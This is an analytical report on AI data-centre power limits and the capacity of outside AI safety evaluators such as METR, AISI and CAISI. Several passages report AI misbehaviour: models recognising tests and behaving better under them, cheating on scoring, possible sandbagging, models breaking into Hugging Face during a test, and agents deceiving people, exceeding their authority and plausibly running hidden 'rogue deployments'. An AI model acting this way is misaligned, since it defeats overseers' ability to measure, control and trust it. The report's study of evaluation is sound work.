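An AI data centre's servers can change their power use by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, because thousands of chips start and stop work together. These swings can destabilise a grid, and few generators can respond fast enough to follow them. Batteries absorb the swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. Batteries produce no energy, but they can let a site run on a weaker connection or with fewer spare generators.

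Flexible demand may be the least burdensome workaround. Grids are built for their busiest hours and have spare capacity most of the time, so a data centre that agrees to use less power during the busiest hours can sometimes connect sooner. A site that halved its power use for 100 hours a year would lose only about 0.6% of its annual computing. FERC's June orders asked grid operators to address new services for flexible users, according to T&D World's *FERC Orders “Aggressive Targeted Action” to Speed Power to Support Data Centers*.

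A developer can also spread its chips over several smaller sites, so that no single site needs as much power. In Epoch AI's data for May and June 2026, four Google sites around Omaha, Council Bluffs, Papillion and Lincoln together had about 510,000 H100-equivalents, while Google's largest single site had 310,000. Training one model across several sites requires fast fibre links and software that can handle slower communication between sites. Serving users is much easier to spread out, because a model takes far longer to compute a reply than the network takes to carry it.

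Small nuclear reactors won't help before the end of the decade. Data-centre operators had signed conditional agreements covering 45 gigawatts by the end of 2025, but the first projects are not due until around 2030.

### Will power stop growth by 2030?

The argument that a lack of power will stop or nearly stop data-centre growth starts from the grid's slow expansion. The insurance broker Howden calculates that since 2000, US grid capacity has grown 2% a year while power to data centres has grown 19% a year. In 2025 data centres took about 5% of grid capacity. To stay at that share until 2030 while growing at current rates, they would need to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid. Howden considers this unlikely, and the amount is at least four times the IEA's forecast for on-site gas.

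But data centres' share of electricity use doesn't have to stay at 5%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028. They can also take a larger share of the grid's output without a matching increase in its capacity if they use less power in the busiest hours. Howden's calculation shows that the grid can't support current growth if data centres' share stays fixed, but it doesn't show that growth must end.

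The IEA's forecast is more careful and implies a sharp slowdown. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Spencer and Singh expect it to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. Total data-centre demand grew 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's earlier projection. The agency also thinks demand could exceed its forecast after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

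Computing capacity can grow much faster than electricity use because chips are becoming more efficient. The record for power capacity at a single site has grown 2.3× a year since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year, so computing capacity per gigawatt has grown about 1.4× a year. If that continued, computing capacity could still grow around 1.8× a year with electricity use growing at the IEA's figure of 25% a year.

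The opposing view is that developers will pay whatever it takes to get power, and deliveries in 2025 and 2026 mostly support it. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in the 18 months to spring 2026. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five named US sites would probably pass 1 gigawatt in 2026. The table compares that forecast with the June 2026 estimates of the sites' computing capacity.

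| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | H100-equivalents in that month | Next large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January | 470,000 | 690,000 in March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | 280,000 | 560,000 in April |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March | 370,000 | 740,000 in June (projected) |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 760,000 | 1.0 million in October (projected) |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July | 510,000 (in May) | 1.0 million in November (projected) |

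New Carlisle drew 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026 with 690,000 to 820,000 H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt probably supports 700,000 to 1 million of them, depending on the chips. By that measure, the first three sites were well short of a gigawatt in their forecast months and reached it roughly two to five months late. Prometheus was close to its forecast date, and Abilene was probably going to be a few months late.

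The delays were small compared with the growth. According to Epoch AI's data, none of the five had any computing capacity at the start of June 2025. A year later they had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents between them, nearly 9% of the world's installed stock.

However, these results are a better guide to 2026 than to 2029, because developers secured much of the power for today's sites before the queues grew this long. Most of the large turbines available before 2031 are already sold, and a transmission line that a utility starts planning now may not carry power until the early 2030s. Sites opening in 2029 and 2030 will depend heavily on power already ordered, on smaller and more expensive generators, and on spare capacity in the existing grid.

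The industry sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, which need roughly 20 gigawatts at 1 kilowatt each. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5× a year and efficiency improves 1.4× a year, the power added each year has to grow about 1.7×. It would reach around 180 gigawatts in the year to mid-2030, six times the turbine output that GE Vernova plans for 2030. Manufacturers couldn't produce that much equipment in time, whatever buyers were willing to pay. Spending would also have to reach about $6 trillion that year, so money would probably run short at around the same point.

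Growth in new capacity is therefore likely to fall below 2.5× a year before 2030, but stay well above zero. If the power added each year grew only 1.3× annually, new capacity would still grow about 1.9× a year. If developers could only add the same number of gigawatts every year, new capacity would grow 1.4× a year as long as chips kept getting more efficient.

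## What does a safety evaluation require, and which inputs are slow to expand?

Safety evaluations depend mostly on experts who design the tests and do the same tasks by hand, early access to the model, and enough time before its release. They also use some computing power, but need little of what slows data centres down. Evaluators can buy more compute and, up to a point, more expert hours, but they can't buy access, which AI companies grant as they choose. Nor can extra funding make one person finish a seven-week task in a week.

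The table divides a test of a model's dangerous capabilities into eight steps.

| Step | Main inputs | Does more money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Specialists, sensitive information | Little |
| Build tasks | Expert hours, months of calendar time | Partly |
| Measure human baselines | Expert hours | Yes, down to the length of the longest task |
| Get the model to perform at its best | Skilled engineers, deep access | Little |
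| Run the tasks | Compute, access | Yes, unless the developer caps usage |
| Check for cheating | Human reviewers, the model's written reasoning | Partly |
| Interpret the results | Senior researchers | Little |
| Report | Reviewers, sometimes the developer's consent | Little |

Evaluators can complete the first three steps before a new model exists, and can reuse that work until models become too capable for it. They repeat the other five steps for each model, usually in the short period before release.

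### Choosing the harm and building tasks

An evaluation starts from a path to serious harm, such as the steps by which a model could help someone attack a power grid. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this risk modelling and uses it to decide which abilities to test. AISI says detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about methods and attackers. This limits who can do the work. Testers also can't carry out the harm itself, so they need a safe substitute, and experts have to check that success on the substitute is evidence about the real danger.

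Specialists then write the tasks. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR employee recalls that many academics were shocked in 2024 by the roughly $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The tasks that challenge current models are often whole software projects, which take much longer to write and test. Several people can write tasks at once, but each task still takes time, and the set may be too easy for new models by the time it is finished.

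The materials for a test can be expensive too. Clients asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, explained that building the test responsibly would require buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose most of its value as a test once the software's maker fixed it. One AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the model would be probing other people's systems during a test.

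### Timing people

A model's score is hard to interpret unless evaluators know how well people do. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is built on this comparison. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon reflects the task's difficulty rather than how long the model works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

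METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours.

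The contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they are a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

METR's estimates of models' time horizons depend heavily on its figures for how long tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) notes that METR's averages ignore failed human attempts, and that METR had to estimate times for tasks nobody completed. Taking failures into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

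The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, so it has little effect on the trend. The error may differ between tasks if stronger contractors attempted the harder ones, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data. METR's measurements are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do, which is what a safety threshold depends on.

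### How METR's tasks ran out

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks at the end of January 2026. Just over three months later, on 8 May, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

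The ceiling exists because METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When so few hard tasks remain, a single faulty one can noticeably change the result.

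Choices in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't solve the problem, because it would give a more precise success rate on those tasks but no information about longer ones.

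Developers often use test results to argue that a model can't do something dangerous, but a test can't support that argument if the model passes it. Claude Opus 4.6 got top marks on the tests Anthropic had used to rule out a higher danger level for earlier models. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague. They may well have been right, but outsiders had no good way to check.

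In its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added harder tasks so that it could measure longer time horizons. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers, and METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones, so METR probably did not time people on all of them.

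### What timing people on longer tasks would cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an evaluator writes 50 tasks of 27 hours each and has three people do every task. The work takes

$$50 \times 27 \times 3 = 4{,}050\ \text{expert hours}.$$

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). The same design would then need tasks about 270 hours long and roughly 41,000 expert hours.

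METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work in another study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the illustrative design would cost $0.6 million now and $6 million a year later. The true price is probably higher. The METR employee's essay estimates that having two people do each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, or about $300 an hour. At that higher rate, the design would cost $1.2 million now and $12 million a year later.

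Even $12 million is trivial for the AI industry, since a 1-gigawatt data centre costs about 2,500 times as much. Finding the experts is harder, because 41,000 hours of work would keep more than 20 of them busy for a year, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people.

Calendar time is a firmer limit. One person working 40 hours a week needs nearly seven weeks for a 270-hour task, no matter how many people are working on other tasks. If the trend held until about March 2028, the horizon would reach roughly 630 hours. One task of that length would take a person 3.6 months, and the horizon would double before the first contractors finished.

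These projections are sensitive to the doubling time. If it is off by up to 10%, the one-year increase could be anywhere from 8-fold to 13-fold. At the 7-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, the increase would be only 3.3-fold, to about 13,000 hours.

Evaluators can also ask experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of timing people doing it, which costs far less but makes the results less certain. Misjudging the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current rate.

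Existing work can supply tasks too. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they have completed some that would take a person weeks. Unsolved mathematical problems can also serve as tasks, but each can be used only once, because later models may learn the published solution in training.

### Getting the best from a model

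Testers who don't try hard may conclude that a model can't do something a determined user could get it to do. METR therefore combines each model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, separate from the real test, so that the adjustments don't inflate the score.

AISI's methods include extra training on relevant examples and bypassing the model's safeguards. Extra training requires deeper access than ordinary users may have, so the developer partly decides how strong the test can be. AISI wrote in 2024 that even with these methods, it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the limit of a model's abilities.

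Engineers have to repeat much of this work for each new model. They set up access, learn how the model behaves and fix errors unrelated to its ability. Hiring more engineers helps only a little in a two-week test, because new hires have to learn the system first.

### Running the tasks

For a time-horizon evaluation, METR has each agent attempt every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious runs. METR skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

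Testers told Axios that compute bills are rising as tests get bigger. In one METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model and could spend up to $10,000 per run. If every run reached that limit, six runs on each of 50 tasks would cost $3 million, more than the human baselines in the 27-hour example. Probably few evaluations cost that much yet, but longer tasks cost more.

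AI companies cover some of the cost by giving METR access and tokens. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free use of the companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Independent funding for compute would reduce this conflict of interest as well as pay for more runs.

Some tests also need a secure environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Testers can isolate models more strictly and monitor them more closely, but Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, doubts that anyone can easily build a secure environment for a system much smarter than its builders.

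### Shorter windows and shared access

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Their reports are not a systematic count, but later accounts agree with them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR in September that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra. METR's time-horizon evaluation alone could take 10 days.

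Testers often can't use the full window either. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests that connection accepts. Suppose an evaluator needs 1,000 runs of eight hours each and the connection supports 50 runs at once. The runs take 160 hours, or about a week. If three such evaluators share the connection equally, each needs 20 days.

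The developer sets the limit on access, so a larger budget wouldn't help. But the developer could raise the limit quickly, since a thousand agents would use only a small part of the computing power of a company with more than a million H100-equivalents. Access is probably the easiest scarce input to expand, if companies want to.

AI companies have little reason to give evaluators more time and access while they are racing to release models and outside testing is voluntary. Chan told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because they have to maintain good relations with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would require legal mandates.

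Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks focusing on the period before release is a mistake, because a dangerous model could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests. Testing during training would give evaluators more time to spot problems, but it would require continuing access to unfinished models, which companies guard more closely than finished ones.

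### Cheating and evaluation awareness

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring software. METR looks for such runs with AI, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones. Missing such a run makes the model look more capable than it is, while counting it as a failure may make the model look less capable, because nobody knows whether it could have done the task as intended. Either way, the run uses compute and reviewers' time but provides little evidence of the model's ability.

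Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It makes tests of behaviour less informative, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p in real use, recognises a fraction a of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of

$$m = (1 - a)\,p.$$

Suppose a model's true rate of misbehaviour is 1%, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The tests will then find misbehaviour in 0.1% of runs. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 would make that figure more precise, but it would still be ten times too low. Normally, 3,000 runs without misbehaviour would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%, but they provide no such assurance if the model recognises every test.

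Testers could correct for this if they knew a, but they generally don't. Chan says models increasingly cheat and recognize when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. However, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for long-term goals. A model that cheats only to finish its current task is less worrying than one with a hidden plan, but its cheating still makes the test results unreliable.

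The best remedies use other kinds of evidence. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both checks depended on information from the developer, and without enough of it, even a large number of test results can be hard to trust.

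### Interpreting and reporting the results

A model with a 27-hour time horizon can't necessarily take over most jobs that last 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The time horizon and these completion rates come from different models and tasks, but the gap between them is large.

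Much of the gap between agents' test results and their performance in real work probably comes from the design of METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear goals that software can score. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result. METR also times people who are new to each problem, and an employee who already knows the project would often be faster. Senior researchers have to spend time judging how much each of these differences matters for the danger in question.

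Equal increases in the horizon don't represent equal amounts of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

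Checking and writing up the results can take longer than running the tests. AISI's automated tests take a few days, but quality checks and reporting bring the total to one or two weeks. Better software can speed up some of this work, and later models may do more of it, but people still have to decide which conclusions they will endorse.

### Assessing a whole company

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assesses what AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have done in February and March 2026, rather than testing one model just before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models.

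METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. It also studied incidents that companies reported publicly or privately. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks of models' tendency to misbehave. Incidents from ordinary use are more informative when a model can recognise tests, but outsiders can't study many of them unless companies share their records.

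METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took extreme actions to gain long-term power.

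These conclusions become outdated quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it published its report about seven weeks after the period the report covered. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by more than a third in seven weeks.

The work also takes a lot of experienced people's time. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software and found weaknesses, though METR thought they would be very hard for current models to exploit undetected. A later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took four METR researchers 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If they worked full time, that is about 1,800 hours, less than half the contractor time in the 27-hour example. Repeating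 a study this size every quarter at four companies would take about 15 full-time researchers.

An evaluator can't fill even fifteen posts like these with short-term contractors, because the researchers need enough experience to judge ambiguous evidence and the companies have to trust them with trade secrets. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee, which should save the time it takes to arrange each new study.

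METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its progress. The company owns almost all of this evidence. For the later Anthropic study, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, but not the information itself. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

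A single company-level assessment can cover all the models a company uses internally, so the evaluation work doesn't have to double when the number of releases doubles.

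## How large is evaluation capacity, and how fast has it grown?

Worldwide, probably a few hundred people outside AI companies test frontier models for serious dangers. METR, which has published more about its finances and staff than most evaluators, has grown by about 1.3× a year since early 2024. Available funding has grown much faster, especially since September 2026, when AI companies began promising to let evaluators work inside them. Most of that money has not yet produced trained staff or finished tests.

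### METR's staff, money and output

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR alone in 2022. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In April 2026 The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives a figure of around 35 for that summer. Going from 20 to 35 in 28 months is growth of

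$$\left(\frac{35}{20}\right)^{12/28} \approx 1.27$$

a year, or a doubling time of almost three years. In October, CNBC (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Even if it had 49, growth since March 2024 would have averaged only 1.4× a year.

These headcounts probably overstate how much capacity METR added. In the spring of 2026, METR moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs, which added employees but not many hours of work. A good number of its staff had worked on AI safety for years before they joined, so part of METR's growth reduced the capacity of other groups.

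METR's funding is harder to turn into a growth rate. CNBC found $13.6 million of contributions in METR's tax filing for 2024. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Capacity depends on how much METR can spend each year, but commitments are promises of money, often over several years, and METR may not keep raising them at this rate. Doubling the $71 million to get a yearly figure, which would imply tenfold growth in two years, could therefore overstate how much capacity has grown.

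| If METR spends the $71 million over | Yearly spending | Multiple of 2024 contributions | Growth a year, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $71 million | 5.2× | 2.3× |
| 2 years | $36 million | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| 3 years | $24 million | 1.7× | 1.3× |

If spread over three years, the new money would support growth about as fast as METR's staff has grown. Some of the $13.6 million in the 2024 baseline may also have been for later years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a large grant in October of that year, and US charities often record a multi-year pledge as income in the year they receive it.

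The number of assessments seems to have risen faster than either. METR's dated list of updates has two evaluations or reviews of developers' work in 2025 and five in the first nine months of 2026. The list omits some big projects. Adding the GPT-5 evaluation to 2025, and the Frontier Risk Report and an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to 2026, gives three in 2025 and seven in nine months of 2026, about three times the 2025 rate. The true increase is probably smaller, because the list may miss other model evaluations from 2025.

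The seven assessments also vary a lot in size. One reviewed a single section of an Anthropic report, while the Hugging Face investigation took two METR employees and a contractor. More work doesn't guarantee a precise answer. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published in November, estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

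METR's software may add evaluation capacity at other organizations, which METR's headcount doesn't measure. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of tests, free of charge, and at least one government unit uses it.

### Other evaluators, and what to leave out

Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. This looks like the fastest growth in the field, but Vals mainly measures how well models do industry-specific work. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, raised $150 million in January and was already selling evaluations at a rate of $30 million a year. Its customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which use the results to improve their products.

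Vals and LMArena, both commercial evaluators, together raised $190 million, well over twice METR's commitments. Combining commercial and safety evaluation into one total for "investment in AI evaluation" therefore makes safety testing look much better funded than it is. Commercial evaluators could still help indirectly by training engineers who later move to safety work.

There is less information about the specialist safety evaluators. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. Neither has enough public data on staff and budget over time to calculate a growth rate. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its methods could be very useful for safety, but it also helps developers debug their models, so only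 some of that money counts as evaluation capacity.

### Governments

The UK's AISI is the largest government body that tests AI models. The UK put £100 million into its forerunner in 2023, and AISI has since reported a budget of about £66 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and had tested over 30 models by the end of that year. The US centre, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year.

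At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million budget is about $86 million, or 8.6 times CAISI's $10 million. This overstates the gap in testing because AISI also pays for outside research, but it is a better comparison than two other possible ratios. Dividing 66 by 10 gives 6.6, which ignores the difference between pounds and dollars. Using AISI's original £100 million gives 13, but that money was a start-up fund for more than one year, while CAISI's budget covers a single year. METR lists AISI among its funders, so adding METR's budget to AISI's would count some money twice.

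CAISI has completed many assessments for its budget. Its predecessor signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and published its first joint evaluation with the UK that November, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, a little over two a month. To add capacity without hiring, it also authorised the data company Scale AI in early 2025 to test models on its behalf. Scale said this would spare the government the cost of building its own testing infrastructure. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so the arrangement has its own conflict of interest.

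The European Union's AI Office must enforce safety rules for the most capable models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says the office lacks the capacity to do so and that nonprofits have stepped in. Founders Pledge gave the research group FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for a consortium that serves the office. METR also has a small contract to advise the office on loss-of-control risks. As long as the office relies on donors to pay for its tests, it has little control over how quickly its capacity grows.

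### The developers' own teams

AI companies probably employ more safety staff than all outside evaluators combined. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people at the four companies, but over ten times METR's staff.

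OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said 373 was too low, though none gave a better figure. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff at the company missed many people whose daily job is reducing risks. The companies may be right, since public profiles often list only the title "member of technical staff". However, 373 could also be too high as a measure of evaluation capacity, because Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and people who train models to behave well, and many of them never run a dangerous-capability test. The count was also taken at only one point in time, so it doesn't measure growth.

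| Body | Staff | Money | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 20 (March 2024), about 35 (summer 2026) | $13.6 million (2024), $71 million committed (February to August 2026) | at least 3 assessments in 2025, 7 in January to September 2026 |
| Vals AI | 8 (start of 2026), about 30 (October 2026) | $40 million round (August 2026) | mostly commercial benchmarks |
| UK AISI | over 100 technical staff (2025) | about £66 million a year | over 30 models (end of 2025) |
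| CAISI | – | about $10 million a year | over 40 assessments (May 2026) |
| Four developers | 373 in safety, by an outside estimate | – | tests of their own models |

### Why money has grown faster than staff

METR asked for funding for all its main lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By the following summer, Barnes said that METR could raise the money it needed but was short of people, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of her interview with Business Insider, reports that she would ideally make the team many times larger. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help.

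Funding can grow faster than staff, because an evaluation organization may need months to find a suitable researcher and more months to train them. At METR's 2024 funding level of about $0.7 million per employee, $71 million would fund its existing staff of 35 for about three years. To spend that money in one year at the same rate, METR would have to roughly triple its staff, to about 100 people.

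Some of the extra money will also go to higher pay. If an evaluator's budget doubles while the cost of each employee rises 30%, it can increase its staff by only 54%. Higher pay adds to the field's capacity only if it attracts people from outside.

Growth also increases the need for security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. As evaluators gain access to unreleased models and trade secrets, they will need security closer to that of the companies they assess, and a 35-person nonprofit has few people to spare for it.

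### Growth from a tiny base

METR grew from one person in mid-2022 to 20 in March 2024, or about 6× a year. At that rate, it would have had about 1,300 employees by July 2026, but it had 35. The early growth rate was high only because METR started with one person, and it fell once METR had 20 people, because hiring 20 more would then only double its size.

Vals's growth rate may soon slow in the same way. It added about 22 people in 2026, which almost quadrupled its staff. Adding 22 more in 2027 would multiply its staff by 1.7, and adding another 22 in 2028 would multiply it by 1.4.

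Cumulative totals are even more misleading, because they keep rising when the pace of work is constant. CAISI's total went from one published evaluation in November 2024 to more than 40 assessments in May 2026, a growth rate of roughly 12× a year. A team that steadily completed two assessments a month would produce almost the same figures. Outsiders would need CAISI's count for each year to tell whether its capacity is growing.

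### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Demand for evaluators jumped in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document in which, NPR reported, they agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

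The largest sum so far comes from Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Spread evenly, the combined minimum is $400 million a year, which is 29 times METR's contributions in 2024 and would pay for almost 600 people at METR's funding per person that year.

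That figure is an expectation, and it may count some money twice if Accenture's investment comes partly out of Anthropic's fees. Accenture can move existing consultants into the work much faster than METR can hire, but even an experienced software auditor has to learn how to get the best performance from a frontier model and how to recognise cheating. The deal will probably add routine testing well before it adds many people who can judge whether a model is hiding something.

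METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much smaller but gives deeper access. The six METR employees there have company hardware and office space but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

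Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic may give it more access later.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects the METR group to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This is a fair objection to treating the arrangement as a full audit, but a small team can still find serious problems if it chooses where to look, as METR's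 one-person test of Anthropic's monitoring showed.

The more immediate problem is extending this approach to more companies. A six-person team at each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would require 30 people, nearly METR's entire staff in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get access to training data, source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

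The engagements are short. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work, and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff.

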